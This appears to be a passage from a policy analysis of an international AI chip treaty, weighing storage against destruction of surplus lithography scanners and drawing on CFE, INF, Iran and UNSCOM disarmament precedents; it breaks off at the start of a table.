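The table compares these options for the 24 surplus scanners. Suppose the state has eight crews, each of which can install one scanner at a time. If a stored scanner takes five months to install, the crews finish eight scanners in each of months 5, 10 and 15. If the state has to buy replacements, the first arrives after the waiting time shown, one more arrives each month, and each takes five months to install.

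The number of crews and the delivery rate are invented. Twelve scanners a year would be about 14 percent of the EUV output ASML plans for 2027, which is plausible for a large customer. The last column shows how many wafers of AI chips the returning scanners could expose in the first two years after the state decides to break the treaty, based on the earlier estimate of about 4,900 wafers a month per scanner.

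| What happened to the 24 scanners | First one back (months) | Last one back (months) | Extra wafers in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, 3 months each to install | 3 | 9 | 2.1 million |
| Stored, 5 months each to install | 5 | 15 | 1.6 million |
| Stored elsewhere, 18 months to rebuild the bays | 23 | 33 | 40,000 |
| Disabled, 9-month wait for parts | 11 | 34 | 450,000 |
| Destroyed, 12-month wait for a new scanner | 17 | 40 | 140,000 |
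| Destroyed, 24-month wait for a new scanner | 29 | 52 | none |

In this example, the treaty permits 240,000 wafers a year. A state with stored scanners that take five months each could use them to expose almost seven years' worth of permitted wafers within two years, in addition to the output of its six permitted scanners. Destroying the stored scanners would prevent nearly all of that extra output.

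Disablement delays the last scanner's return almost as long as destruction does, 34 months against 40. But it allows about three times as many extra wafers in the first two years because the first scanners return sooner. A treaty that classed disablement as permanent based on the last scanner's return date would overrate it.

In theory, storage away from the fab does surprisingly well, because a state that had to rebuild the bays from scratch would need 23 months to get its first scanners running again. But the state could rebuild the bays before leaving the treaty and tell inspectors that they were for making phone processors. New replacement scanners also need bays, which the table assumes are ready when the machines arrive.

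How quickly stored scanners could return to use depends heavily on the number of crews. With 24 crews, all of them would be back in five months, while with four crews the last would take 30 months. Toolmakers' engineers normally help to install their machines, so the scanners could return much more slowly if ASML recalled its staff when the first seal was broken.

At full capacity, the six permitted scanners could expose about 700,000 wafers in two years. If the other parties consider 500,000 wafers strategically significant, even destroying all 24 surplus scanners would not prevent the state from reaching that level. If their threshold is two million, the state could reach it within two years with a stored surplus but not after destroying the surplus.

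### If no one sells replacements

ASML probably wouldn't sell replacements to a state that had broken a treaty, because the other parties could ask the Dutch government to block the sales. The table assumes that it would. Export controls already keep ASML from selling China any EUV scanners or its best immersion machines. A state with no supplier would have to build its own, so the time needed to replace its equipment would depend on how long that took.

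Among the states that cannot buy chipmaking tools freely, China is furthest along in making its own. It has reportedly built a prototype EUV scanner, but production is still years away. Immersion DUV is closer. Citing one unnamed source, Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026 (*Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*) that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun mass production. The company was founded in August 2023 and has absorbed engineering teams from two older Chinese lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). The news site The Information, which broke the story, said the company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

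If Aishengna met that plan, it would have built 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027, one more than the 24 in the example. A treaty that had China scrap 24 of its immersion scanners could therefore lose its effect fairly quickly if the new machines were as good as the old ones, but they aren't yet. Potkin's source said that the Aishengna machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that a handful of machines is little evidence of whether a fab can run them reliably over thousands of wafers.

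It is unclear whether even that handful is in use. Two days after the Reuters story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion scanners for testing on a 28-nanometer process, well short of the most advanced. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* doubts that mass production has begun. It says there have been no reports of evaluation machines reaching chipmakers, although the DIGITIMES report seems to be one. It estimates that a chipmaker would spend about a year comparing the first machine with ASML's and another year qualifying more of them for a single layer of the chip, with further layers taking longer. If testing began in July 2026, volume production would be unlikely before the second half of 2028.

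Even then, replacing the old scanners one for one might not restore the old output. If a domestic scanner exposed half as many wafers an hour, the state would need 48, and building them would take more than two years at the planned 2027 rate. ASML shipped more than five times as many immersion scanners in 2025 as Aishengna plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined.

Destroying some other types of tool would gain much less time. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese companies ACM Research, AMEC and Naura already mass-produce very good etching, deposition and cleaning machines. SMEE also makes dry DUV scanners, an older type without the water layer. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that its machines have processed more than ten million wafers and are available over 92 percent of the time. Those figures may be inflated,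 since Global Times is a state newspaper repeating a company's claims. Still, China could clearly replace a scrapped dry scanner without ASML's help.

Refusing to sell replacements also encourages a state to build its own. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, says in Sterling's article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that US export controls unintentionally created a business case for Chinese lithography. Chinese chipmakers would normally reject a machine that is slower and costs more per chip, but they may accept one if they expect to lose access to ASML's. A treaty that destroyed their ASML scanners and blocked replacements would give them an even stronger reason to accept domestic machines. The delay caused by the treaty would be long at first but would shrink as those machines improved.

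A treaty could slow this by limiting the production of chipmaking tools as well as chips. Besides its rules on transfers, the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips. That restriction might cover the development of a better scanner, but it would probably not stop a company from building more scanners to a finished design. Without a limit on toolmaking, the parties would have to recalculate every few years how much delay destruction had achieved.

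### Iran's centrifuges

States have faced a similar choice with nuclear equipment. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran put its surplus centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, into monitored storage instead of destroying them. That probably made the deal easier for Iran to accept. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits and brought stored machines back into use. Seals on the stored equipment gave other governments a warning, but Iran could still reuse the machines because they had not been destroyed.

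Unlike the deal, military attacks in 2025 destroyed or put out of action all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). The institute judged that the attacks also destroyed Iran's ability to make new ones. For the first time in more than 15 years, Iran had no identifiable way to produce weapon-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants.

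Destroying 22,000 centrifuges clearly set Iran back, but the institute could not say how long Iran would now need to start again. It left out the estimate of breakout time that it had regularly published, because it would have had to guess how many centrifuges Iran had made but not yet installed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks, and said it would not be able to restore that knowledge.

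For chipmaking tools, this is a strong argument for completing the baseline before choosing what to do with the surplus. Storage depends on monitoring, which can lapse when the deal does. Destruction remains effective after a lapse, but its value is also uncertain if the owner may have more machines elsewhere. EUV scanners should be easier to count than centrifuges, which Iran made by the thousand. They would also be much harder to replace for a state that couldn't build its own. Etchers are closer to centrifuges in both respects, at least in China.

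### Arguments for keeping the tools

The parties may have miscalculated how many scanners the state needs to reach its wafer limit. If each scanner exposes only 27,000 wafers a year, the lowest rate in the earlier calculation, the six permitted ones can expose 162,000, a third less than the treaty allows. If the state's other scanners were in storage, it could ask the other parties to release a few and have them running in about five months. If they had been scrapped, it would have to wait at least 17 months for a replacement, and probably longer with the present backlog.

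Even if the count was right, an earthquake or a war could cause the same shortage by putting one of the few advanced plants out of action for a long time. Other states would then want to make more phone and server processors, and stored scanners would let them do so within months. The single sealed spare in the example would make little difference. A larger reserve would help more, but every added scanner also shortens breakout time.

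Governments will also think about what happens if the treaty collapses. A government that has kept its promises would not want to discover, after destroying its scanners, that a rival had cheated. Storage would let it resume production quickly, which might deter the rival from cheating.

Destruction also affects states unequally. If the agreement collapsed, an ally of the Netherlands could buy new scanners from ASML, while China might not be able to buy even the immersion machines it uses now. The US Congress is considering a bill that could block those sales. A rule requiring every state to destroy the same share of its surplus could therefore reduce China's long-run production far more than that of the United States, even if both complied fully. China would have good reason to reject that rule but might accept sealing the same machines.

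Owners are also likely to accept storage more readily because they keep the machines and can hope to use them again. That hope will weaken with time, since after ten years in a warehouse a scanner might need parts that nobody makes and engineers who have retired. Long storage could therefore effectively disable a machine by degrees, and nobody could say exactly when it became unusable.

### Arguments for destroying them

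A state gets all these benefits even if it breaks the treaty. If a government has 24 sealed scanners, only its own choice not to use them and the other parties' response if it did would keep it from making another 1.6 million wafers in two years. A new government could reverse that choice, but it could not restore scanners that had been destroyed.

Stored tools could also make a crisis worse. Suppose two rivals each have 24 sealed scanners and relations between them break down. Each knows that the first to break the seals will have working scanners months before the other. Even a government that would prefer to keep the treaty might start reinstalling its machines for fear that the other was about to. If both had destroyed their surplus, neither could gain much from acting a few weeks earlier, and they would have more time to settle the dispute.

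Even if the company that owns the scanners wants to comply, its government or an invading army could seize them. A warehouse full of working scanners would be valuable to either.

Scher and colleagues note that concentrating assets also makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, so a state might not attempt a breakout if it expected others to disable them. They are discussing AI chips, but the same would be true of a warehouse of scanners. This deterrent depends on other governments being willing to attack the warehouse. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so attacking a warehouse in either country would be an extremely dangerous way to enforce a limit on chips. Destroying the scanners while everyone still agreed to it would avoid this problem.

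The strength of these arguments depends on how fast the other parties can respond. They would learn of a broken seal almost at once. If the stored scanners took five months to install and the first wafers took another four months to become finished chips, the other parties would have about nine months before the first extra chips appeared. Storage might be enough if they could agree on sanctions and cut off spare parts in three months, and if those measures worked, but if they needed two years to agree, only a much longer delay would help.

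### Does the argument for keeping chips apply to tools?

Scher and colleagues chose to monitor AI chips rather than destroy them. They accepted that destruction would lengthen breakout time but did not consider that benefit "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips."

Destroying surplus tools causes a much smaller loss than destroying working AI chips. A working chip can run existing models that people find useful, and they lose that benefit when the chip is destroyed. A surplus scanner has no permitted use, so destroying it takes away no service that people have today. Its owner loses the resale value, which may be a lot of money, and the chance to use it later. Tools also stay dangerous for longer than chips, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict their transfer more tightly.

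Their reasoning about breakout also assumes that production is hard to start. If all existing AI chips were gone, they argue, a rogue actor would first have to develop the means to make new ones, which would take a long time and be conspicuous. A state with 24 sealed scanners and the etchers to go with them would need much less time and be much less conspicuous. Leaving the surplus tools intact would therefore undo much of the benefit of a treaty that did destroy chips.

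The case for keeping surplus equipment is stronger for chipmaking tools than for chips, because a stored tool is easier to monitor than a working chip. Inspectors only have to confirm that a stored scanner hasn't moved or run, while checking a working chip means telling permitted uses of AI from prohibited training, which is technically difficult. When inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This is essentially storage under seal, and treating surplus scanners the same way would be consistent with it.

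Destroying surplus scanners would not stop a state from seizing the chips that the draft lets it keep. The scanners would matter if the state needed many times more chips than it had. Under the draft, MIRI's judgment therefore probably carries over to tools when the main fear is a fast breakout with existing chips. It is much weaker when the fear is a large build-up over several years, and weaker still under a treaty that stopped the replacement of old chips, because new production would then become the main source of computing power.

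## How the CFE and INF treaties defined destruction

Parties that decide to destroy a scanner need a rule for telling when it is destroyed. A phrase like "permanently inoperable," which the 2025 draft uses, would leave owners and inspectors to argue over each machine. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) settled most such arguments in advance for tanks, aircraft and other weapons, and it specifies some cuts to the millimeter. The INF Treaty had a similar protocol for missiles, and for thirteen years it also allowed inspectors to watch the gates of missile plants.

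### A general test and a list of cuts

The CFE Treaty uses "reduction" for any approved way of removing a weapon from a state's count, which usually meant destroying it. The general requirement is that a state reduce its weapons "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes." The treaty's reduction protocol lists procedures for each type of weapon, and a state meets the requirement by following any one of the procedures for that type.

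The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, a US commentary, describes the general test as the legal standard to fall back on when the parties disagree about whether a state has followed the detailed procedures. Under those procedures, inspectors only have to check that the damage is in the right places, rather than judge whether a good workshop could repair a particular tank. The owner chooses how to cause the damage, so a crew can use either plastic explosive or TNT.

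A state could cut a tank up, blow it up, crush it or smash it. Most chose cutting, which took the following steps:

| Step | What the tank loses |
|---|---|
| Remove the turret, and the equipment on the chassis that the weapons need to work | The means of aiming and firing |
| Weld the breech block to the breech ring in two places, or cut through one side of the ring | A working breech, the part that closes the rear of the gun |
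| Cut the gun tube no more than 100 millimeters from the breech ring | The barrel |
| Cut off one trunnion, a pivot on which the gun tilts, and its mount in the turret | A place to mount another gun |
| Cut two pieces from the rim of the turret opening in the hull, each spanning at least 60 degrees and at least 200 millimeters deep | The ability to carry another turret |
| Cut out the parts of both hull sides that contain the openings for the final drives, the last gears before the tracks | The ability to move |

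According to the commentary, the overall aim is to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armor protection. The commentary links specific cuts to specific aims only for armored combat vehicles, but the cuts for tanks are nearly the same.

Any one of the cuts to the gun would stop the tank from firing. The others make it harder to repair with spare parts. A spare barrel would not fix a tank whose breech had been cut, and the hull could not hold even a complete spare turret. The commentary explains the artillery rule the same way. Some guns have replaceable barrels, so a state that destroyed only the barrel could fit a new one to the old breech.

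Chipmakers and toolmakers also keep spares. A treaty that required the owner to destroy one essential part of each scanner would achieve little if the owner had a stock of that part. The drafters would have to choose several parts that the owner is unlikely to have in reserve, and toolmakers' parts records would help them choose.

### Damage that inspectors can measure

The other methods also have tests an inspector can apply on the spot. If a state crushes a tank, the hull and turret must each end up at least 20 percent narrower. If it drops a wrecking ball on the tank, the hull must crack in at least three places and the turret in at least one, and the gun tube must be visibly cracked or bent. A crushed aircraft must lose at least 30 percent of its height, width or length.

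A state can also cut an aircraft's fuselage into three parts. It has to sever the nose just forward of the cockpit and the tail in the central wing area. Neither cut may follow an assembly joint, where the manufacturer joined two sections, because a workshop might rejoin sections separated there.

The same precaution makes sense for a scanner, which the manufacturer builds in modules and ships in many crates. Separating the modules causes no lasting damage, so inspectors should not count it as destruction, however many pieces result. The percentages are of little use. An owner could remove the mirrors or lenses and then make the scanner's housing 20 percent narrower, leaving the most valuable parts unharmed. The measurements would have to apply to the critical parts.

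### What had to arrive at the reduction site

The protocol's presentation standard lists the parts each item must still contain when it arrives for destruction, so that owners can't remove them first. A tank must have its hull, turret and main gun, including the gun tube, breech, trunnions and trunnion mounts. The owner may keep any other part, such as the engine. For a combat aircraft, the list contains only the fuselage. According to the commentary, the negotiators left out the wings because several states insisted on keeping them.

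The parts also have to arrive as a "complete assembly." Otherwise, a state could collect pieces from derelict tanks and present them as a tank it had already taken apart. Under the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a state gets credit only for weapons it had declared in the treaty area at signature, so it cannot meet its obligation by bringing in old tanks from elsewhere.

The assembly rule caused most of the formal disputes that US teams recorded. In October 1992, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher's team arrived at Dabrowa Gornicza in Poland and found the parts of 43 T-55 tanks in stacks. According to an account of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the Americans objected that they could not tell whether the parts came from tanks or from a store of spares. The Poles replied that stacked parts were easier to transport and that smashing worked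 better on separate components. Gallagher's team recorded the components' serial numbers, watched the smashing for three days and confirmed that all 43 tanks had been destroyed. Poland later presented its weapons assembled.

In another case, ten of 38 armored personnel carriers in Slovakia arrived without turrets. The Slovaks said that only one version of the vehicle had ever had a turret, and the treaty's consultative body later added the turretless version to its list of equipment. Hungary presented 18 old T-34 tanks without breech blocks, but had documents showing that a factory had destroyed 86 such blocks in 1989. Gallagher accepted this and only noted it in his report. By the same account, US team chiefs declared only four "ambiguities" in 110 reduction missions, and all four concerned presentation.

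Requiring owners to present a complete scanner at a central site would be impractical, because they would have to spend months reassembling a machine that was about to be scrapped. It would be better for inspectors to record the components' serial numbers, as Gallagher's team did in Poland, and compare them with ASML's records to check that the parts belonged to the declared machine. Inspectors could also examine the scanner in the fab before anyone took it apart.

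A chip treaty should also allow less salvage than the CFE treaty did. The CFE limits applied to whole weapons, and a tank engine has little military use without a tank. But a spare light source or set of optics could bring another scanner back into service. ASML already reuses most of the parts customers return, so owners would have a strong commercial reason to ask for salvage rights. A safer rule would list the harmless parts an owner may keep and require the destruction of everything else.

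### Bulldozers, museums and accidents

A state did not have to destroy every surplus weapon. It could convert some tanks and armored vehicles to civilian use, an option that the Soviet Union in particular wanted. The protocol allows fourteen purposes, including bulldozers, cranes and fire-fighting vehicles. The parties also allowed several other alternatives to destruction, all within limits:

| Alternative | Limit for each state |
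|---|---|
| Convert tanks to civilian use | 5.7 percent of its tank ceiling, up to 750, or 150 tanks if that is greater |
| Convert armored combat vehicles to civilian use | 15 percent of its ceiling, up to 3,000, or 150 vehicles if that is greater |
| Put weapons on static display | 1 percent or eight items in each category, whichever is greater |
| Use vehicles as ground targets | 2.5 percent of tanks, 2.5 percent of armored combat vehicles, and 50 self-propelled guns |
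| Use aircraft for instruction on the ground | 5 percent of combat aircraft and 5 percent of attack helicopters |
| Shoot down combat aircraft as target drones | 200 |
| Claim credit for accidental losses | 1.5 percent in each category |

For instance, a state with a ceiling of 5,000 tanks could convert 285. A state with a ceiling of 2,000 could convert 150, the minimum allowance, because 5.7 percent of its ceiling was only 114. No state could have a ceiling above 13,300, and 5.7 percent of that is 758, so the cap of 750 had almost no effect.

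To convert a tank into a bulldozer, the owner first had to disable the gun in much the same way as for destruction and cut away part of the roof and front armor. The tank then counted as reduced, even if the bulldozer was unfinished. The commentary attributes this rule to the Soviet Union, which wanted to meet its deadlines. To keep track of half-converted tanks, the treaty required the owner to report them until the work was finished. If the owner abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle.

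According to the commentary, the negotiators could not agree on a right to watch target drones being shot down, so they capped the number of aircraft that could be destroyed this way and required documentary evidence within 90 days. A chip treaty could similarly limit credit for scanners destroyed by fires or earthquakes. Photographs and an insurer's report might be enough for the owner to get credit for one or two scanners, but not for a whole fab's scanners.

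The CFE protocol also let each state keep two working examples of every type of weapon for museums. That exception was trivial beside thousands of tanks, but it would matter in a chip treaty that permitted only six scanners. A research institute or museum that wanted a scanner would have to accept a disabled one or have it count toward the state's limit.

Turning tanks into bulldozers has no clear counterpart in chipmaking. A tank can still push earth without its gun and roof, but a scanner has no obvious use without its optics and can still make AI chips with them. Assigning a scanner to make phone processors should therefore not count as conversion.

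### The easier cuts of 1993

The drafters expected the procedures to change. Any state could propose a new method, and states could use it after approval by the Joint Consultative Group, the committee in which the parties handled problems with the treaty. According to the commentary, this clause came from states that had many weapons to scrap and feared the original procedures would be too burdensome.

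On May 11, 1993, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved several easier options for destroying tanks. A crew could cut a tank's gun tube 200 millimeters from the breech ring instead of 100, or leave the tube in one piece and cut a slot at least 150 millimeters long through it. The crew could remove one piece from the rim of the turret opening instead of two, and cut out the final drive opening on one side of the hull instead of both. States could still use the original procedures.

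A tank with one final drive opening missing still cannot drive normally, so the new cuts probably met the general test. But they left less damage for a workshop to repair. A chip treaty would need a similar way to update its procedures, because ASML will sell models that the drafters have never seen. Owners might use these updates to make destruction cheaper and less thorough. To guard against this, the treaty could require independent engineers to try to repair a sample machine before the parties approve a new method.

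Crews mainly used cutting torches. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, Poland smashed many of its weapons by repeatedly dropping an eight-ton ball on them from a crane. The hard part was finding a surface that could survive the blows, and the Poles patented the material they used. No state used explosives or crushing. NATO countries had tried to develop a cheap explosive method, but their tests went badly. Crushing worked if the crew heated the metal first, but it cost too much. The protocol let states choose their method, so they could find out for themselves which ones were practical.

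### How inspectors checked the reductions

A state could not refuse a reduction inspection, and other states could carry out as many as they liked. The state that owned the weapons reduced them in announced periods of 30 to 90 days and gave at least 15 days' notice of each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The notice listed the site, the weapons, the units they came from, the method, and the last day inspectors could see the weapons intact.

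Inspectors had the right to stay for the whole period, but that was expensive and rarely worthwhile. Usually, a team came at the start to record serial numbers or put its own marks on the weapons. It compared the numbers with the owner's logbook, perhaps watched the crew destroy one or two items, and left. At the end, the same team or another checked the numbers or marks on the wreckage against the list. This worked because a severed tank is unmistakable and very difficult to restore in a few weeks. For scanners, it would work only if the marks were on the critical parts, such as the mirrors, because inspectors could not tell from a marked frame whether the original mirrors had been destroyed.

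Owners could still dispose of the wreckage before every interested party had inspected it. In the autumn of 1993, a team led by the American major Henry Storey arrived at Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armored personnel carriers. A Hungarian team had already confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, and Storey's team had no definite proof that those 44 had been scrapped. NATO teams had met the same problem several times before, because Eastern European states were allowed to inspect each other and the owners then disposed of the wreckage. NATO responded by offering Eastern inspectors places on its own teams and by sharing its inspection data. A chip treaty could avoid the problem by requiring the owner to keep the critical parts until every party that wants to inspect them has done so.

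The treaty also staggered the reductions. Each state had to complete at least 25 percent within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 and all of them within 40. It could use up to 20 sites at a time, but no more than two during the first 120 days, when inspectors were still checking the original declarations. A similar early limit would be especially useful for chipmaking tools, because a mistake in the declarations is harder to find once the owner has scrapped the machines.

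The CFE Treaty's *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996) reports that by May 1996 the parties had reduced more than 58,000 weapons and carried out more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds. The Acronym Institute puts the number of weapons destroyed or converted by the end of the 40-month reduction period at more than 50,000. Belarus, Ukraine and Russia missed the deadline for some of their weapons. Moscow had also promised additional reductions beyond the Urals, where inspectors had no right to go, so NATO could check those only by satellite, according to *Reduction Years*, a chapter on the treaty's implementation.

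Part of the decline in European arsenals had causes other than the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two alliances' combined holdings fell from 195,147 weapons in July 1992 to 130,813 in November 1995, a drop of about 64,000. If the parties destroyed or converted little more than 50,000 of these, other causes account for as many as 14,000. The United States, for example, sent many of its tanks in Western Europe to the Gulf War and did not bring them back.

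NATO countries also gave weapons to each other. The United States had to give up 1,898 tanks when it signed the treaty. It destroyed only 639 and gave nearly 2,000 to Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The recipients took on the obligation to reduce along with the weapons, so the alliance as a whole still had to meet its limit. But the transfers modernized the recipients' armies, and the tanks that the United States destroyed were old M-47s. If a group of allies could share a limit on scanners like this, they would probably scrap their slowest machines and give each other the faster ones, which is another reason to limit the scanners' combined speed.

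### How the INF Treaty eliminated missiles

The INF Treaty was simpler in one respect because it banned all the missiles it covered. The United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with the launchers and support equipment, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The deadline for the shorter-range missiles was 18 months. Extracts in the Los Angeles Times (1987) show that each side also had to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination facilities within 90 days and keep them there until it destroyed them.

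Moving the missiles early reduced the danger while they awaited destruction. If a country needed two years to destroy 24 scanners, it could likewise remove them all from the fab in the first few months.

The INF Treaty's elimination protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, was meant to let inspectors determine the type and number of the items and to prevent anyone from restoring them for prohibited purposes. Crews burned or blew up the stages of ballistic missiles and crushed or blew up what was left. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut up the launchers. The Soviet Union could also dispose of up to 100 of its SS-20 missiles by launching them during the first six months.

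However, the owner could keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that either side could put the warheads on missiles the treaty did not cover. As with the CFE salvage rules, the negotiators let owners keep valuable parts. They could accept this because they wanted to eliminate a type of missile, and both countries had plenty of other warheads. A chip treaty could not make the same concession for scanner optics, which are among the hardest parts to replace.

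Inspectors from each side watched the other side's eliminations. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* describes the American and Soviet team chiefs signing the report together when the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, ahead of the June 1 deadline. The United States eliminated 846 missile systems and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* page.

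Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were in countries that were not parties to it. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the United States and the Soviet Union needed those countries' consent to carry out inspections there. A chip treaty would face a similar problem with fabs that a company from one country owns in another. It would have to specify which government is responsible for the tools and which must admit the inspectors.

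### The missile factories kept their equipment

The INF Treaty appears not to have required anyone to destroy production equipment. Its elimination protocol lists missiles, missile stages, front sections, launch canisters, launchers, transporter vehicles, erectors, launch stands and training versions of some of these. It does not list machine tools or assembly lines. The treaty did cover "support equipment," but only in the categories the parties listed, which concerned handling and launching missiles.

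The INF treaty banned new production of the missiles it covered, and the United States and the Soviet Union each monitored one plant in the other's country. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a former Pershing rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Americans therefore checked departing vehicles and containers that were big enough to hold a banned missile.

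The right to inspect lasted thirteen years, until the end of May 2001. During that time, the commission that handled problems with the treaty met 26 times, and the parties agreed on 16 amendments to the document that set out how inspections worked, according to the U.S. State Department. The two governments evidently had a lot to work out, even though each had only one monitored plant. The ban on production had no end date, so it continued after 2001 without these inspections.

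The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department accused Russia every year from 2014 to 2018 of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Longer monitoring at Votkinsk might not have caught the missile, since it was a different type and Russia could have built it elsewhere. But destroying every declared missile did not remove the ability to build new ones, because the treaty left the industry intact.

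A chip treaty that only limits output could have the same problem. Watching the gates would also work less well at a fab than at Votkinsk. A missile stage is several meters long, and permitted and banned stages differ in size. Boxes of wafers for AI chips and for phone chips look the same from outside, so inspectors would have to examine the chips or follow production inside the fab.

### Company property

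Both treaties dealt with weapons that governments owned, so a defense ministry could order its army to deliver tanks to a reduction site. Most scanners belong to companies, which would lose future sales as well as the machines. Their governments would need a legal power to take the machines and probably money to pay for them. The companies would also have to let foreign inspectors near equipment whose design and settings are trade secrets.

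According to the Federation of American Scientists account, economic, strategic and military pressures also drove many of the CFE cuts, and Russia's were largely due to its economic and political troubles. The treaty's record is therefore strong evidence that inspectors can verify the destruction of thousands of large machines when the owners are fairly willing to give them up. It is weaker evidence about owners who want to keep using their machines, as most chipmakers would with a working scanner.

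A chip treaty would also need a general test that rules out restoring a tool or its critical parts for any purpose. The CFE test rules out restoring a weapon "for military purposes," so a former tank can still work as a bulldozer. Under similar wording, a chipmaker could claim it had restored a scanner only to make phone processors.

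## What happened to dual-use production equipment in Iraq and under the chemical weapons ban

Between 1991 and 1998, UN inspectors in Iraq oversaw the destruction of furnaces, fermenters, chemical reactors and other production equipment, much of which could also have made civilian goods. The CFE and INF treaties do not seem to have required anyone to destroy the machines that make weapons. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, so its experience is a poor guide to what states would accept in a chip treaty, but it is more useful for deciding which machines are worth destroying and for seeing what can go wrong afterwards.

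### The mandate in Resolution 687

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 3, 1991, set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. According to Marauhn (1992), the Council had never before responded to the development, production and stockpiling of particular kinds of weapons. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw this disarmament, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program, as the Arms Control Association explains.

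*Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) circulated a report in which UNSCOM reviewed nearly eight years of this work. Iraq was supposed to declare everything the resolution covered, and UNSCOM would check the declaration. The items then had to undergo "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" under international supervision. For missiles, the resolution covered major parts and the facilities for repair and production. For chemical and biological weapons, it also covered research, development and support facilities.

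These categories could include almost any workshop that had ever made a missile part. The resolution did not explain when an ordinary lathe counted as part of a missile factory, or when rendering a machine harmless was enough. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq from November 2002 until shortly before the invasion of March 2003. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* blamed the resolution's lack of specifics for years of controversy, and recommended a mandate as specific as circumstances allow, with changes as needed.

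### Iraq's refusal in February 1992

The first serious dispute over production equipment began within a year. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, wrote to Iraq on February 14, 1992, about destroying its missile production and repair facilities, and Iraq replied on February 28 (UN Security Council, 1992). By then a team had arrived to start the work. Iraq refused to let the team begin, and UNSCOM withdrew it on February 29 (The American Presidency Project, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Iraq's Compliance With United Nations Security Council*, 1992).

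Iraq had an argument for keeping equipment, because the resolution allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers and some of the same equipment could make those. According to *Iraqi Missile Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the inspectors who visited in February saw Iraqis repairing production equipment, and the director of one plant told them he could be making motors for short-range rockets again within six months. In March, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz went to New York to argue that many of the condemned items had civilian or other permitted uses. Ekéus replied that the dispute was about the capability to produce and repair missiles.

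Aziz and Ekéus could both have been right about the same lathe, because Aziz was talking about its intended use and Ekéus about what Iraq could do with it. Owners and inspectors would have much the same argument over a scanner that makes phone processors and could make AI chips. It helps to settle in advance whether the treaty's rules depend on intended use or capability. For surplus tools, only capability makes sense, because a government that breaks out of the treaty has by definition changed its intentions.

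Iraq gave way after the Security Council condemned its refusal in mid-March. By March 25, Derrick Boothby, the leader of a new inspection team, had confirmed that the Iraqis had begun destroying the equipment, including precision lathes and machinery for making missile bodies. In April and May, inspectors watched them destroy 45 production items and 10 buildings, according to CNS. This included most of what Iraq had refused to destroy in February.

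Much of the equipment was for the Badr 2000, a solid-fuel missile that Iraq had been trying to produce. UNSCOM eventually recorded the destruction of 11 buildings and nearly 80 pieces of equipment and tooling from that project. Four years later, Iraq admitted that it had also diverted some of the project's critical tools and materials and secretly buried them while it was openly arguing over other machines.

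Iraq backed down because the Council was united and the country was under sanctions. UNMOVIC considers unity among the Council's permanent members a prerequisite for effective inspections. If the United States or China refused to scrap its scanners, it could veto any resolution against itself. The parties to a chip treaty should therefore agree on the list of machines before the treaty takes effect, when the only consequence of a refusal for the other states would be a failed negotiation.

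### Which machines UNSCOM chose to destroy

UNSCOM became more selective with Project 1728, in which Iraq had tried to make engines for the Al Hussein, a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile. For years, Iraq maintained that the project was mainly for developing welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. In 1992 it also claimed that the war had destroyed all the machines. UNSCOM traced more than a hundred surviving machines and, in February 1995, divided them into three groups, which it lists in the report from Türk and van Walsum.

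| UNSCOM's decision | Machines | Number |
|---|---|---|
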